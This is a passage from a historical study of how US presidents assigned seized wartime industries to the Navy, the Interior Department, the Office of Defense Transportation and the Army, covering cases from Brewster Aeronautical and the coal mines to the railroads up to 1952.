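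The union complained to the board but did not strike again. Winkler credits this to Bowen's work on safety. Accidents had killed several workers in the 1930s, and foremen had pressed men to work in dangerous conditions. Bowen gave new employees safety training, brought in consultants to look for hazards, and dealt with many complaints on his rounds. Workers also had less reason to strike because they had just received a raise and the shipyards had more work than they could handle.

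Winkler puts productivity in the last three months of 1941 at 28, 22 and 39 percent above its level in the second quarter, when the yard was under private management. The yard launched ten ships during the seizure and completed the cruiser *Atlanta* in December, four months ahead of the contract date despite losing a month to the strike. These results do not show how much Bowen contributed, because work on *Atlanta* had been ahead of schedule before the strike, and a yard that was expanding rapidly might have improved under anyone. But they do show that an admiral could replace a shipyard's top management without slowing production.

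The attack on Pearl Harbor gave the Navy an opportunity to return the yard. On December 10 the union sent Bowen a resolution pledging to increase production, and he advised Knox to return the yard "while the going was good". Roosevelt ordered it returned to U.S. Steel on January 5, 1942, although the membership question was unresolved. Knox congratulated Bowen on the Navy's "enhanced prestige". The union got its membership clause on May 29, in an agreement that the new War Labor Board negotiated, according to a shipyard history hosted by Columbia University.

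### Brewster Aeronautical, April and May 1942

The Navy seized the Brewster Aeronautical Corporation when its workers were not on strike. *Time* counted it as the fifth firm the government had seized since war began in Europe, and the first seized outside a labor dispute.

Brewster, a former carriage maker, had only 40 employees in 1932, but by 1941 it had contracts worth nearly $110 million from the U.S. Navy, Britain and the Netherlands. The fullest account of what followed is the official history of the Naval Air Development Center, which later occupied one of Brewster's factories. The company made parts in Long Island City and Newark and assembled planes at a new plant in Johnsville, Pennsylvania, which the government had paid for and leased to it for a dollar a year. It had promised the first of its new Buccaneer dive bombers by mid-February 1942. When it had still not delivered one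 by April 18, Roosevelt ordered the Navy to take over. George Westervelt, a retired Navy captain, took command three days later and gave "dissatisfaction with management" as the reason for the seizure.

People disagreed about what had gone wrong:

- Senator Harry Byrd said the Long Island plant was running at 40 percent of capacity and blamed slowdowns by the workers.
- The president of the United Auto Workers claimed that "aliens" were managing the firm and asked the FBI to investigate.
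- Officials at Johnsville blamed subcontractors who had not delivered parts, and the Navy itself, which kept changing the design.

The *Philadelphia Record* then published a different explanation. It reported that two brothers, Alfred and Ignateo Miranda, and an associate had set up three companies to handle Brewster's parts purchases and export sales, and had drawn off about $5.5 million in twenty months. Stockholders had received $290,000 in dividends over the same period. The Mirandas had spent twelve of those months in jail or on parole for smuggling arms to Bolivia.

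Brewster's officials resigned, and the Navy installed a new board under C. A. Van Dusen, a veteran aircraft engineer. On May 20, after Westervelt had been in charge for a month, Roosevelt ordered Knox to give up the plants. Roosevelt found that private managers would now run them in a way consistent with the war effort, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Under Private Operation* (1942).

Roosevelt's finding proved too hopeful. Brewster kept missing its schedules, and the Navy kept replacing its leaders without seizing it again. Early in 1943 a three-member panel under Van Dusen took control of the 27 percent of the stock held by the Mirandas, their associate and the former chairman. Frederick Riebel, formerly the Navy's production troubleshooter at the plant, became president. The Navy also persuaded Henry Kaiser, the West Coast shipbuilder, to take charge without pay, as Time's *Again,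 Brewster* reported the following year.

Brewster had problems beyond its directors. In August 1943 its workers struck for four days in a dispute over the plant guards, who belonged to both the union and the Coast Guard Reserve. The Coast Guard had arrested four guards for disobeying its orders. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war production, found that 24 engines had sat unused for a month for lack of mounting bolts. Time's *Flicker of Hope* (1943) quoted a newspaper claim that the company had delivered no planes to the Navy since the strike. By then Brewster had had four managements in two years. Riebel resigned after seven months, and Kaiser took over as president. According to Time's *A Prayer for Henry*, Westervelt told a committee that the Navy should move all of Brewster's contracts to other companies if Kaiser failed too.

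Kaiser did much better than his predecessors. A local newspaper, cited in the NADC history, reported that he had raised output by 350 percent and cut the labor per plane from 32,000 hours to 13,000. Time reported that the company had started to make money by the time he left in May 1944. Days later the Navy canceled the remaining half of its contract for Corsair fighters, Brewster's only work. The Navy was cutting its fighter purchases by $181 million, and the other two makers of the Corsair, United Aircraft and Goodyear, still built it for less. Thousands of workers lost their jobs, and others stayed in the plants for two days in protest, setting a production record at Johnsville.

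Brewster's dive bomber arrived too late to matter. The company built 771, including the British version, and none appears to have flown in combat, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Historic Aircraft's Lackluster Performance, Part II* (2017). *The Brewster Aeronautical Corporation*, a conference paper on the firm's collapse, lists bad management, poor engineering, corruption, labor trouble and suspected sabotage among the causes. A new board could address two or three of these at most. In his month in charge, Westervelt had time to remove the people who had mismanaged the company, but not to organize a factory.

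The Navy eventually took over the Johnsville plant. In July 1944 it moved in a unit that fitted finished aircraft with radar, weapons and other improvements, and retrained former Brewster production workers for the job. The unit worked on more than 1,370 planes before Japan surrendered.

### Los Angeles Shipbuilding, December 1943

Roosevelt also seized other suppliers that he thought were performing badly. In 1943 he ordered the Navy to take over the Howarth Pivoted Bearings Company of Philadelphia so that it would be "effectively operated" in making war materials. In *Executive Order 9351*, he cited the company's contracts with the Navy and the Maritime Commission but did not mention a strike.

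A larger case was the Los Angeles Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Corporation in San Pedro, California, where the Navy had about $64 million in equipment and contracts. A naval board of investigation visited the yard in September 1943. Its main concern was the repair ship USS *Ajax*, on which the yard could not account for $5 million to $7 million. The board blamed inefficient management and a poorly organized union, not fraud. The yard had a system for billing the Navy but no real system for tracking its costs. After the Navy failed to persuade the managers to make changes, Roosevelt ordered the seizure on December 8.

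The Navy sent Bowen, who seized seven more plants for it after Kearny. He found the yard in worse condition than the board had realized. Winkler writes that the Navy inventoried the assets and then handed the yard to Todd Shipyards, which already ran several others. Todd managed it until the end of the war and afterwards bought it.

In his memoir, Bowen claimed that the seizure saved the government more than $13 million, noting that *Ajax* had cost $24.8 million while a yard in Camden, New Jersey, had built her sister ship for $12.8 million. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and two ships are a small sample, but a difference of almost two to one is hard to explain without poor management. The Navy could make this comparison because it had bought the same ship from two builders. A department that had never bought a ship would have had trouble telling whether the yard was badly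 run or the work was difficult.

Todd also brought a whole organization experienced in the same work, which the Navy had not supplied at Brewster. There the Navy had installed new directors and left the rest of the company to them. The cases also differ in that Brewster was trying to build a new airplane, while San Pedro was building ships to an established design. Even so, Todd's yard stayed in business until 1989.

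### The San Francisco machine shops, August 1944

In San Francisco the Navy had to enforce a labor ruling against workers who were refusing overtime. Many of the 99 firms it took over were small, and some had little obvious connection to the Navy. They included an envelope company, a lithographer, a maker of neon signs and a manufacturer of laundry machinery. At the American Can Company the seizure covered a machine shop and two factories. The Navy could hardly have replaced the managers of so many different businesses, and Roosevelt told it to leave them in place as far as possible.

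Roosevelt's 1944 order also settled whether the Navy had to apply a labor board's terms, a question he had left open at Kearny. Bowen had spent months there telling a union that he had no instructions on the Mediation Board's recommendation. The 1944 order required the Navy to observe the terms that the regional War Labor Board had set on April 20, as the national board had modified them on June 3. Naval officers had no discretion over those terms, so workers could not hope to get better ones by holding out against the Navy.

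The government enforced the ruling mainly through penalties on individuals, such as the loss of gasoline rations. Civilian agencies and the draft system controlled these penalties, so the Navy needed their help. Roosevelt's August order had not mentioned these agencies. In April 1945, the Navy had to seize another San Francisco firm, the United Engineering Company. For this seizure, *Executive Order 9542* (Truman, 1945) listed the agencies that had to cooperate with the Navy, including the Selective Service System, the War Manpower Commission and the Office of Price Administration, which ran rationing.

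### The oil refineries, October 1945

The Navy's largest assignment came after the fighting ended. In September 1945 oil workers who had worked long hours during the war struck for higher pay and a shorter week. On October 4 Truman authorized Forrestal, by then Secretary of the Navy, to take over 26 strikebound oil producers and refiners, according to *Navy to Operate Oil Plants* in Papers Past.

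The Navy was not the obvious choice, because the government already had a civilian operator who knew the oil industry and a way to call in soldiers. Earlier that year, when labor disputes stopped or threatened to stop work at several oil plants, Truman had given them to the Petroleum Administrator, a civilian official who oversaw the wartime oil industry. They included a Humble Oil refinery at Ingleside, Texas (*Executive Order 9564*), and the Texas Company's plants around Port Arthur (*Executive Order 9577-A*). In another of these orders, Truman told the Secretary of War to protect the plants and workers if the Administrator asked (*Executive Order 9540*).

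Truman, in his *Statement by the President Concerning Government Operation of Petroleum Refineries*, said there was "no other way" to keep the armed forces from running short of oil. He also mentioned redeployment and demobilization, which meant moving millions of people across oceans. The Navy had an evident stake in the oil because it had ships to fuel, but that does not explain why Truman passed over the Petroleum Administrator. He may have wanted a permanent department with officers across the country, since this strike involved far more plants than the earlier disputes and the Administrator's wartime office had a limited future. It was also easier to claim that a civilian industry was still essential to the war effort, as the law required, if the Navy took it over.

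People's World, a left-wing labor paper, reports that the union's leaders ordered their 43,000 striking members back to work the day after the seizure. It also reports that the union had accepted a compromise from Truman's labor secretary, which ten of the eleven companies in the talks had rejected. The strikers therefore had little reason to resist a seizure that took control of the plants from the companies. They went back so quickly that the Navy's ability to run a refinery can have had little to do with their return.

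## The Interior Department and the coal mines

Roosevelt and Truman assigned all their coal mine seizures to the Interior Department, a civilian agency. They asked it to take possession of whole coalfields, with hundreds of thousands of workers. Its main opponent was John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, whose members generally refused to work without a contract.

### Why presidents chose Interior

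The first national seizure came on May 1, 1943, after the union refused to let the War Labor Board arbitrate its dispute with the mine owners, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018). Roosevelt gave the mines to Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, who also headed the wartime agency for solid fuels, according to Papers Past's *Firm Action*. Ickes's department included the Bureau of Mines, whose inspectors had won the right in 1941 to enter private mines. He therefore had staff who knew both the coal trade and the mines. His successor, Julius Krug, also held the solid-fuels post and used it to freeze coal stocks in November 1946, days before a strike.

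Roosevelt assigned the Army only to protect miners who returned to work. Soldiers had reopened a North American Aviation factory by clearing pickets away from workers who wanted to get in, but few miners wanted to go back, and the Army could not replace half a million of them underground. William Green, the president of the AFL, said in 1946 that neither bayonets nor court orders could produce "one single ton of coal."

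Later orders divided the work in the same way. *Executive Order 9478* (Roosevelt, 1944) gave Interior more mines in Pennsylvania and West Virginia and required the War Department to cooperate. *Executive Order 9548* (Truman, 1945) gave Interior the mines producing anthracite, or hard coal.

### The strikes of 1943

The miners struck for five days in early June 1943, a month after Ickes took possession of the mines. He responded as an employer might, announcing that the government would fine 530,000 miners a dollar for each day missed and give the money to charity. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *New Agreement* (1943) put the total at $26.5 million, but its own figures give $2.65 million.

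By the autumn the government had returned the mines to their owners. Strikes broke out again in October, and on November 1 Roosevelt ordered a second seizure. Roosevelt (1943), in *Executive Order 9393*, set the usual limit of 60 days after production recovered. Roosevelt (1943), in *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines*, said that he appreciated the miners' desire to work under a contract and that, in a change from the first seizure, he had authorized Ickes to negotiate one with them for the period of government operation. The contract had to follow a recent War Labor Board opinion, and the board had to approve it. Roosevelt's 1944 orders for the Toledo and San Francisco machine shops included no such authorization.

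In May 1944 the board approved an agreement between Lewis and 70 percent of the soft-coal mining companies. According to Papers Past's *Coal Wage Agreement*, there were four general strikes in the year it took to reach the agreement. At least one took place while the government held the mines.

Brinley (1967) argues in *Government and Labor*, a thesis on the coal dispute of 1946 and 1947, that the seizures of 1943 and 1945 had brought the miners a generous contract with the government, and that the threat of another seizure did not influence their union in 1946. The union had defied the War Labor Board and come out ahead, whereas the side that defied the board at S. A. Woods and Ken-Rad lost by the seizure.

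### Running the mines through their own managers

Soft-coal miners stopped work on April 1, 1946, after talks on a new contract failed. On May 21, Truman's *Executive Order 9728* (1946) directed Krug to take over the mines. Krug set up a Coal Mines Administration in his department the same day, a participant recalled in *The Texas Observer* (1978).

The office Krug had created in a day could not have run the industry directly. The government still held 2,531 mines in April 1947, according to *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck 1947), a chronology with documents published by the Russell Sage Foundation. Truman told Krug to leave the companies' managers in place, as Roosevelt had done in the Toledo and San Francisco orders. Each mine had an "operating manager for the United States," normally the company's own manager, who dealt with the Administration's area officers.

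The companies also kept the financial risk. Under the Administration's regulations, as Chief Justice Fred Vinson later summarized them, none of the earnings or liabilities belonged to the government. Anyone with a claim could still sue the companies. But the Administrator could remove any operating manager. Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's chronology, said the Administrator became "a kind of chief personnel manager for the industry," while the owners went on making policy.

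The federal government had so little presence at the pits that possession depended heavily on paperwork. In June 1946 the deputy administrator issued an order releasing certain mines, which raised doubts about whether the government still held those of the Carter Coal Company in West Virginia. Truman had to sign a further order to take them, according to the Truman Library's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*.

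### The Krug-Lewis agreement

In the failed talks, the union had mainly sought a health and welfare fund, along with binding safety rules and the right to organize foremen. The operators told Truman they would accept arbitration only on wages and hours. They said the fund would cost $70 million a year and was a matter for Congress, which had declined to make the Bureau of Mines' safety recommendations compulsory.

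Krug settled with Lewis in eight days. They signed an agreement at the White House on May 29, and it ended the strike. Its main terms went well beyond wages:

- Miners received another $1.85 a day.
- The operating managers had to pay five cents for each ton of coal into a welfare and retirement fund. The government and the union would each appoint a trustee, and those two would choose a third.
- Trustees whom Lewis appointed would take over the money that companies deducted from wages for medical care.
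- The director of the Bureau of Mines would write a safety code, and the Administrator could discipline or replace managers who broke it.
- A committee of miners at each mine could require the manager to pull workers out of any area that it believed to be in immediate danger.

The operators had no part in the agreement. The next day they protested that it was unfair and ruinous.

Krug could do this because Truman's order authorized him to negotiate with the miners' representatives and then ask the National Wage Stabilization Board, which had taken over wage control, to approve new terms. The 1943 Act let any operating agency apply for such changes, but the Army preferred to leave contracts to the parties who would be bound by them, as it had at Air Associates in 1941.

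Later events in coal give the Army's caution some support. In September the Administration brought the miners and operators together and offered the Krug-Lewis agreement as a starting point. The northern operators were ready to negotiate on that basis, but the southern operators opposed the safety code, the welfare fund and the unionization of foremen. Lewis said he had no proposals to make and was still waiting for a firm offer. The meeting broke up after three days and never resumed. Lewis already had a contract he liked, and the southern operators hoped Congress or the courts would free them from it, so neither had much reason to hurry.

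However, the agreement restarted production within days, after ten weeks of on-and-off talks between the union and the owners had failed. Its main innovations also lasted. Brinley finds that the union again won major concessions on safety and welfare in its 1947 contract with the owners.

### Naval officers in a civilian department

Admiral Ben Moreell, an engineer who had founded the Seabees, the Navy's construction battalions, ran the mines day to day. Sobocinski (2021), in *Winning Hearts and Mines*, an article for the Navy's medical department, says that Truman, then a senator, had called on Moreell in 1943 to help negotiate with striking oil refinery workers. Truman chose him again in 1946 as a negotiator for the mines. Moreell began as Krug's deputy and was soon acting as Coal Mines Administrator. According to Time, he was doing all he could to return the mines to their owners, and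 had set up a Supreme Court test case on whether foremen could unionize.

Krug and Lewis had agreed on a survey of medical care, housing and sanitation in the coalfields, and Moreell asked for Rear Admiral Joel Boone, a Navy doctor, to direct it. Boone formed five teams of naval officers, each with a doctor, an engineer who knew housing, a welfare specialist and a clerk. He ordered everyone to report by June 3, five days after Krug and Lewis signed their agreement. The teams studied 260 mines in 22 states and found serious deficiencies. Their report criticized the union as well as the companies, yet Lewis ordered 25,000 copies. The Navy was useful because it could reassign specialists at a few days' notice. Interior could hardly have moved as fast with civilians, whom it would first have had to hire.

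When Moreell reached the Navy's retirement age in September, Captain N. H. Collisson, also of the Navy, replaced him. In February 1947 the miners' welfare fund had $13.5 million in a New York bank account. The account was in the name of the head of the Navy's Bureau of Supplies and Accounts because nobody had yet appointed the fund's trustees.

The coal mines nevertheless remained under civilian control. Moreell and Collisson answered to Krug, commanded no troops at the mines, and did work that a civilian with the same experience could have done. Truman's order made this arrangement easy because it let Krug act through any person he chose and required all federal agencies to cooperate. A civilian gave the orders and answered for the results, but the miners did not necessarily negotiate with civilians.

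### The strike of November 1946

On October 21, 1946, Lewis demanded that the government reopen the contract. He relied on a clause in the miners' 1945 agreement with the operators that let either side call a conference and, if it failed, end the contract. He said the Krug-Lewis agreement had carried this clause forward. Krug and Collisson replied that the Krug-Lewis agreement ran for as long as the government held the mines.

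The administration then undercut them on October 29, a week before the congressional elections, when Attorney General Tom Clark ruled that Lewis could ask to reopen the agreement. Truman endorsed the ruling. Wieck notes that nobody had consulted Krug, who was traveling in the West. Talks began on November 1, but Krug did not attend until November 11. On November 14 he told Lewis to take his wage demands to the owners, because the government was only the "interim custodian" of the mines. Lewis answered that the miners would not deal with "parties who have no status under the contract," and gave notice that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. Clark then advised that Lewis had no power to end it.

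On November 18 the government obtained an order from federal judge Alan Goldsborough telling Lewis to withdraw the notice. Lewis ignored it. Miners began to leave that day, and by midnight on the 20th the strike was in full force against the government, which had signed their contract. Cities dimmed their lights, and the Office of Defense Transportation cut passenger service on coal-burning trains by a quarter. The War Department said it was ready to help if the Coal Mines Administrator asked, but that he had not.

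Truman fought the strike through the courts instead. On December 3 Goldsborough found Lewis and the union guilty of contempt, and the next day he fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. The strike might have ended sooner without the trial. According to a newspaper columnist whom Wieck cites, Lewis and the operators were close to a settlement on December 3, when word came that Truman did not want one until the court had "slapped down" Lewis. On December 7 Lewis sent the miners back to work on the existing terms until March 31.

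### United States v. United Mine Workers

The union appealed, and the Supreme Court took the case directly. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. The union argued that the act protected the miners because they still worked for the same companies under the same managers. The government argued that they now worked for the United States.

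On March 6, 1947, five of the nine justices held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act did not apply. Writing for the Court, Vinson pointed out that the government could remove the managers and so kept "ultimate control." He also relied heavily on the Krug-Lewis agreement, which the government had negotiated alone with the union. It covered subjects that an employer normally bargains over, and the operators had opposed many of its terms. Lewis had written of the 400,000 men who "now serve the Government." The bargaining that gave the miners their welfare fund thus helped to remove their protection against injunctions. If the Interior Department had kept the old terms, as the Army usually did, the government would have had a weaker claim to be the employer.

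Justice Felix Frankfurter disagreed on this point. In his view the government was "running" the mines, but not as an employer in the sense that the owners had been. He still voted to uphold the conviction for criminal contempt, because the union had a duty to obey the order until a court decided whether the judge could issue it. Seven justices in all upheld the contempt convictions. The Court kept Lewis's fine at $10,000 but cut the union's to $700,000, with another $2.8 million due if it did not withdraw its notice within five days of the Court's mandate. Lewis withdrew the notice on March 19.

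### The Centralia explosion

On March 25, 1947, an explosion at a government-held mine in Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 of the 142 men underground. Lewis accused Krug of "criminal negligence" for failing to enforce the safety code, according to a newspaper in the DigitalNC archive (1947), and stopped work across the soft-coal industry for six days of mourning. The contract allowed him to call memorial periods, so the government could not easily treat the stoppage as another illegal strike.

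Lewis had strong evidence. Federal inspectors made 1,723 inspections between July 29, 1946, when the code took effect, and the day of the explosion. They found 46,521 violations, an average of 27 per inspection, and only two mines that fully complied. Throughout that time, Krug had the power to discipline or replace managers for these violations. On April 3 he closed 518 mines, which employed 102,000 workers, until they were safe, and let the other 2,013 reopen after a review. Some state inspectors disputed his findings, and a spokesman for the Illinois operators said that a six-day week left no time for safety work.

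Krug had the authority to close a fifth of the mines in a day, but he depended on the companies' managers for coal, and strict enforcement of safety rules would have stopped much of the production that the government had seized the mines to protect. The government operated the mines only in name, which left the managers in charge of ventilation and blasting but made Krug, a cabinet secretary, answerable for the deaths.

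The government's power to hold the mines ran out on June 30, 1947, and it returned them to their owners after thirteen months.

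## Railroads, trucks and transit under the Office of Defense Transportation and the Army

Seized transport companies allow a fairer comparison between agencies than seized coal mines, which all went to the Interior Department. Roosevelt and Truman gave some carriers to the Office of Defense Transportation, a civilian agency, and others to the Army. They took over the national railroads four times, assigning them to the civilian office once and to the Army three times. One short Midwestern railroad was under both for three weeks.

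### The Office of Defense Transportation

Roosevelt created the Office of Defense Transportation on December 18, 1941, to direct the wartime use of the country's railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its first director was Joseph Eastman, the chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. According to Time, his tasks were to keep troops and war materials moving, coordinate the transport policies of other federal agencies, restrict civilian traffic where necessary, and pool equipment. These tasks did not require him to operate a railroad.

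The Office of Defense Transportation had departments for highways, railways, waterways and liquid cargoes, and lawyers in six cities, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Defense Transportation*. It had no soldiers or police. To run a seized carrier, it appointed a federal manager who answered to the director. It ran the American Railroad Company of Puerto Rico in 1943 and 1944, and Truman later assigned it the Illinois Central (White House, *Executive Order 9602*) and the Monongahela Connecting Railroad (White House, *Executive Order 9736*). Truman abolished the office in July 1949.

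### The Toledo, Peoria and Western, 1942 to 1945

The office's first seizure was the Toledo, Peoria and Western, a railroad with a hostile owner. The line had only 239 miles of track, between Effner, Indiana, and Keokuk, Iowa, but transcontinental freight could save days by using it to avoid Chicago. Time reported that George McNear had bought the railroad at auction in 1926 for $1.3 million, and that it earned $365,000 on revenue of $2,775,000 in 1941.

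McNear had fought for fifteen years against the work rules of the Railroad Brotherhoods, the unions of train crews. One rule counted a 100-mile run as a full day's work. Under another, a road crew that spent ten minutes moving cars in a yard could claim an extra day's pay at the yard rate. McNear offered to pay engineers $13.44 a day instead of $11.57, and firemen $10.41 instead of $9.46, if the unions gave up such rules. But he ran the road with 55 crewmen a day, and the unions insisted it needed 83.

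A strike by 105 engineers and trainmen began in late December 1941. McNear hired replacements, and the strike turned violent, with shootings and burnings. Courts convicted three union men of conspiring to blow up one of the railroad's largest bridges. On February 27, 1942, the War Labor Board ordered arbitration. The unions agreed, but McNear refused because he thought the government's mediators favored labor. When Roosevelt appealed to him personally, McNear replied to the White House three days later with a 5,000-word telegram, sent collect.

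In *Executive Order 9108*, Roosevelt (1942) directed Eastman to take the railroad and run it on whatever terms of employment he thought "advisable and proper" until the board approved a settlement. The order contained no promise to let the owner's managers carry on. According to a later court opinion, *Toledo, P. & W. R. R. v. Stover*, Eastman appointed John Barriger, one of his associate directors, as federal manager on the day of the order, and Barriger took possession on March 22.

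Barriger rehired all the strikers, kept the men whom McNear had hired to replace them, and stopped contesting the work rules. The tracks and finances were sound, so his main job was to win back shippers. In April the railroad took in $210,000, twice the January figure but less than it had taken in a year earlier. An arbitrator then awarded the workers raises that Time put at $3,200 a month.

McNear's main complaint was about costs. After a year he used the government's filings to compare Barriger's and his successor's results with his own. According to Time, the government had 48.8 percent more employees and paid 35.3 percent more in wages, but ran only 3.3 percent more train-miles. McNear had an interest in the result, and train-miles do not show how much freight each train carried. The figures are still plausible, because the increase from 55 crewmen to 83 is 51 percent, close to the overall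 rise in employment, and Barriger had also kept the replacements. The extra cost may therefore come mostly from accepting the unions' side of the dispute, which any operator who wanted the strikers back would have had to do at least in part.

McNear, the owner, got little from the railroad meanwhile. *Executive Order 9320* (Roosevelt, 1943) let the Office of Defense Transportation use net earnings to pay the railroad's lawful debts and preserve the property. It limited executives' salaries and barred dividends. McNear would have to wait for the settlement of his claim against the government.

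The seizure lasted more than three years and kept the trains running, but it did not reconcile McNear with the unions. After the government returned the railroad, its workers struck again. Nineteen shippers put up $10,000 for a lawyer, who persuaded a federal judge to name a receiver to run the trains during the strike, according to Time. The railroad was solvent, and no judge had done this before. The strike lasted 19 months, and someone murdered McNear before it ended, according to Trains' *Toledo, Peoria and Western strike ends*. The employees went back to work under new management.

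### The national railroads under the Army, 1943 to 1944

The Army took over nearly every railroad in the country in the last week of 1943, after three unions had called strikes for December 30. On December 27 Roosevelt (1943) ordered the seizure of the railroads, express companies, terminals and sleeping-car companies, citing the 1916 transport law, which names the Secretary of War. The Army had a long written plan, dated the same day, for possessing and operating the railroads, according to *National archives* (2016), a post on a blog about military railroads.

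Time's *Labor* (1944) described the seizure at the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha. A major and a lieutenant colonel arrived at eight in the morning with a mimeographed copy of the order and knocked on doors until they found a vice president. The company's president, Bill Jeffers, shook their hands and told them to ask for anything they wanted. His assistant gave them an advertising folder with a map of the railroad, and they settled at desks down the hall. Trains ran as usual, and the companies still collected and kept the fares.

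The Army commissioned railroad executives as officers to get the expertise it needed. Frederick Williamson, the president of the New York Central, became a colonel and took charge of the eastern region. Six other heads of major railroads became colonels and stayed in their jobs. They reported to Major General C. P. Gross in Washington. He was the Army's Chief of Transportation, and his staff already included railroad men on loan.

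An Army commission put a railroad executive under military orders while he kept his job. It also gave him authority over neighboring railroads, including competitors, that he could not have had as a civilian. A small railroad did not need even one officer. The Army sent a lieutenant to a four-mile line in Strasburg, Pennsylvania, which had two employees, and withdrew him after four days.

The unions resented the seizure, mostly because of how Roosevelt had handled their wage claims. Fifteen unions, with 1.1 million members, had given in before the Army arrived, and Time found them as angry as the three that had held out. They had waited more than a year for a raise, and Roosevelt had taken over their case a day before they were due to argue it to the National Mediation Board, the agency that handled railroad disputes. The three holdouts said they had only postponed their strike. William Davis,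 the chairman of the War Labor Board, said that giving one agency the final word on wages would be good government. The Army held the railroads for three weeks, until January 18, 1944.

### Philadelphia, August 1944

The Army's task in Philadelphia was much harder. On August 1, 1944, white workers at the Philadelphia Transportation Company struck because the company had begun training Black employees to drive trolleys. Driving paid better than the trainees' previous jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

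The system carried 300,000 war workers a day. By the first night, the strike had cut the city's war production for the Army by half and for the Navy by 70 percent, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Racial violence followed. Two white men in a passing car shot a thirteen-year-old Black boy in the chest, according to the *Timeline* in Temple University's online exhibit about the strike.

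The War Labor Board did not act, because the recognized union, the Transport Workers Union, opposed the strike and so had not broken the 1943 Act. The case went straight to Roosevelt. On the evening of August 3, Roosevelt (1944) authorized the Secretary of War to take over the transit system, and Major General Philip Hayes took charge of it.

Hayes first appealed to the strikers over the radio to return for the 5:30 shift the next morning, Time reported. They stayed out, although the government now held the company. On August 5 troops arrived and camped in Fairmount Park. The Inquirer and Temple University's *What*, another page of the exhibit, put their number at 5,000, while the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Transportation Company (PTC) Strike* gives 4,000 and says all were ready to drive trolleys and buses. The troops guarded employees who wanted to work and ran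 some of the cars themselves.

Hayes ordered the strikers back to work by the next day. Those who refused would lose their draft deferments or become permanently ineligible for defense work. The strike ended on August 6, but soldiers rode on every vehicle for another ten days to keep the peace. One of them described his post on Diamond Street as "worse than Germany" to the Daily News decades later.

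The strikers failed to keep Black workers out of the drivers' jobs, and by October the company had sixteen Black drivers. Kirkpatrick (1944) recounted in *United States v. McMenamin* that the government also indicted some of the strikers under the 1943 Act's ban on instigating strikes at seized facilities. Because the ban applied only once the government held the company, Roosevelt's order let prosecutors charge the leaders of an unofficial strike, whom the War Labor Board could not discipline through their union.

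### Trucks in the Midwest and Chicago, 1944 and 1945

Eight days after he sent the Army to take over Philadelphia's transit, Roosevelt put a group of Midwestern trucking companies under the control of the Office of Defense Transportation. The office ran them through regional operating sections in Des Moines, Kansas City, Omaha and Minneapolis. Philadelphia's transit was a single system in a city with violence in its streets, and it needed soldiers quickly, while the trucking companies were scattered over several states.

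One of them, Wheelock Brothers, later sued for the use of its business from August 11, 1944, to July 24, 1945 (Whitaker 1950, *Wheelock Bros., Inc. v. United States*). In July 1948 Congress created a Motor Carrier Claims Commission to hear truckers' claims for losses from the office's seizures of 1944 and 1945. The commission sat until the end of 1952, so the government spent far longer considering what it might owe the owners than the year or so it had held their companies. Mine owners had kept the financial risk under the Interior Department's regulations, but many truckers plainly thought that the office had cost them money.

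In May 1945 labor disputes disrupted trucking in and around Chicago. Truman again chose the civilian office, but *Executive Order 9554* (Truman, 1945) allowed its director to ask the Secretary of War for protection, equipment and manpower, and required the Secretary to provide what he thought necessary. The order excluded trucking companies that the office already held under the 1944 order.

The Army had a similar supporting role in the coalfields, but it could only guard miners who chose to work. In trucking, the Army had its own trucks and men who could drive them, so the civilian director could replace strikers, at least for urgent freight, without handing the companies over to the Army.

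### The national railroads in 1946 and 1948

Truman seized the national railroads on May 17, 1946, nine months after the war ended. In the White House's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, he found that strikes would "unduly" impede the war effort, a finding the 1943 Act still required. He placed the railroads under the Office of Defense Transportation, but his aide John Steelman negotiated with the unions. The main union leaders were Alvanley Johnston of the engineers and Alexander Whitney of the trainmen, according to EBSCO's *Truman Orders Seizure of the Railroads*.

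Johnston's and Whitney's members struck on May 23, while the government held the railroads. On May 25 Truman went before Congress and asked for the power to draft strikers into the Army. The two unions settled that day on terms he had proposed.

The Office of Defense Transportation had little to do with the result. It could not raise wages on its own authority or punish anyone for staying home, and the crews had no reason to end their strike because the seizure changed nothing about their jobs. The effective threat came from the president and involved military service, and he could have made it whichever agency held the railroads.

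Two years later, Truman (1948) seized the railroads again in *Executive Order 9957* and put the Army in charge of them. The Office of Defense Transportation still existed, but the 1943 Act had expired, so he relied on the 1916 law.

### The Army's long seizure, 1950 to 1952

The Office of Defense Transportation no longer existed by 1950. The Switchmen's Union struck the Rock Island railroad on June 25, the day North Korea invaded South Korea, and Truman ordered the Army to take the railroad on July 8. The union wanted a 40-hour week at 48 hours' pay. The conductors and trainmen made similar demands and set a national strike for August 28. On August 25 Truman ordered the seizure of 196 more railroads, effective August 27, under another executive order, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*.

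The fullest account of what the Army did next is in *Brief for Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, which the unions' lawyers, O'Brien, Weyand and colleagues, filed in the Supreme Court's steel case in May 1952. They wanted the Court to rule that the president had no inherent power to seize property, but much of their account rests on Army documents and testimony from the unions' own lawsuit.

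The Army signed an operating agreement with each railroad within days of taking it. In it, the Army claimed only the rights it needed to prevent a labor dispute from interrupting service, and left the rest to the company. It raised no flags, made no inventory and stationed nobody at the individual railroads. The companies hired, fired and assigned workers as before, kept their profits, and signed more than a hundred contracts with the unions. The Army's lawyers ruled that the railroads did not have to ask the Army before agreeing to a union shop, in which every worker had to join the union.

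The lawyers did not mention that the Army, as in 1943, commissioned railroad presidents to direct its regions. A photograph caption in Utah Digital Newspapers describes John Farrington of the Rock Island in a colonel's uniform. The government had seized his railroad in July, and by the end of the summer he was overseeing it and 20 others for the government from Chicago.

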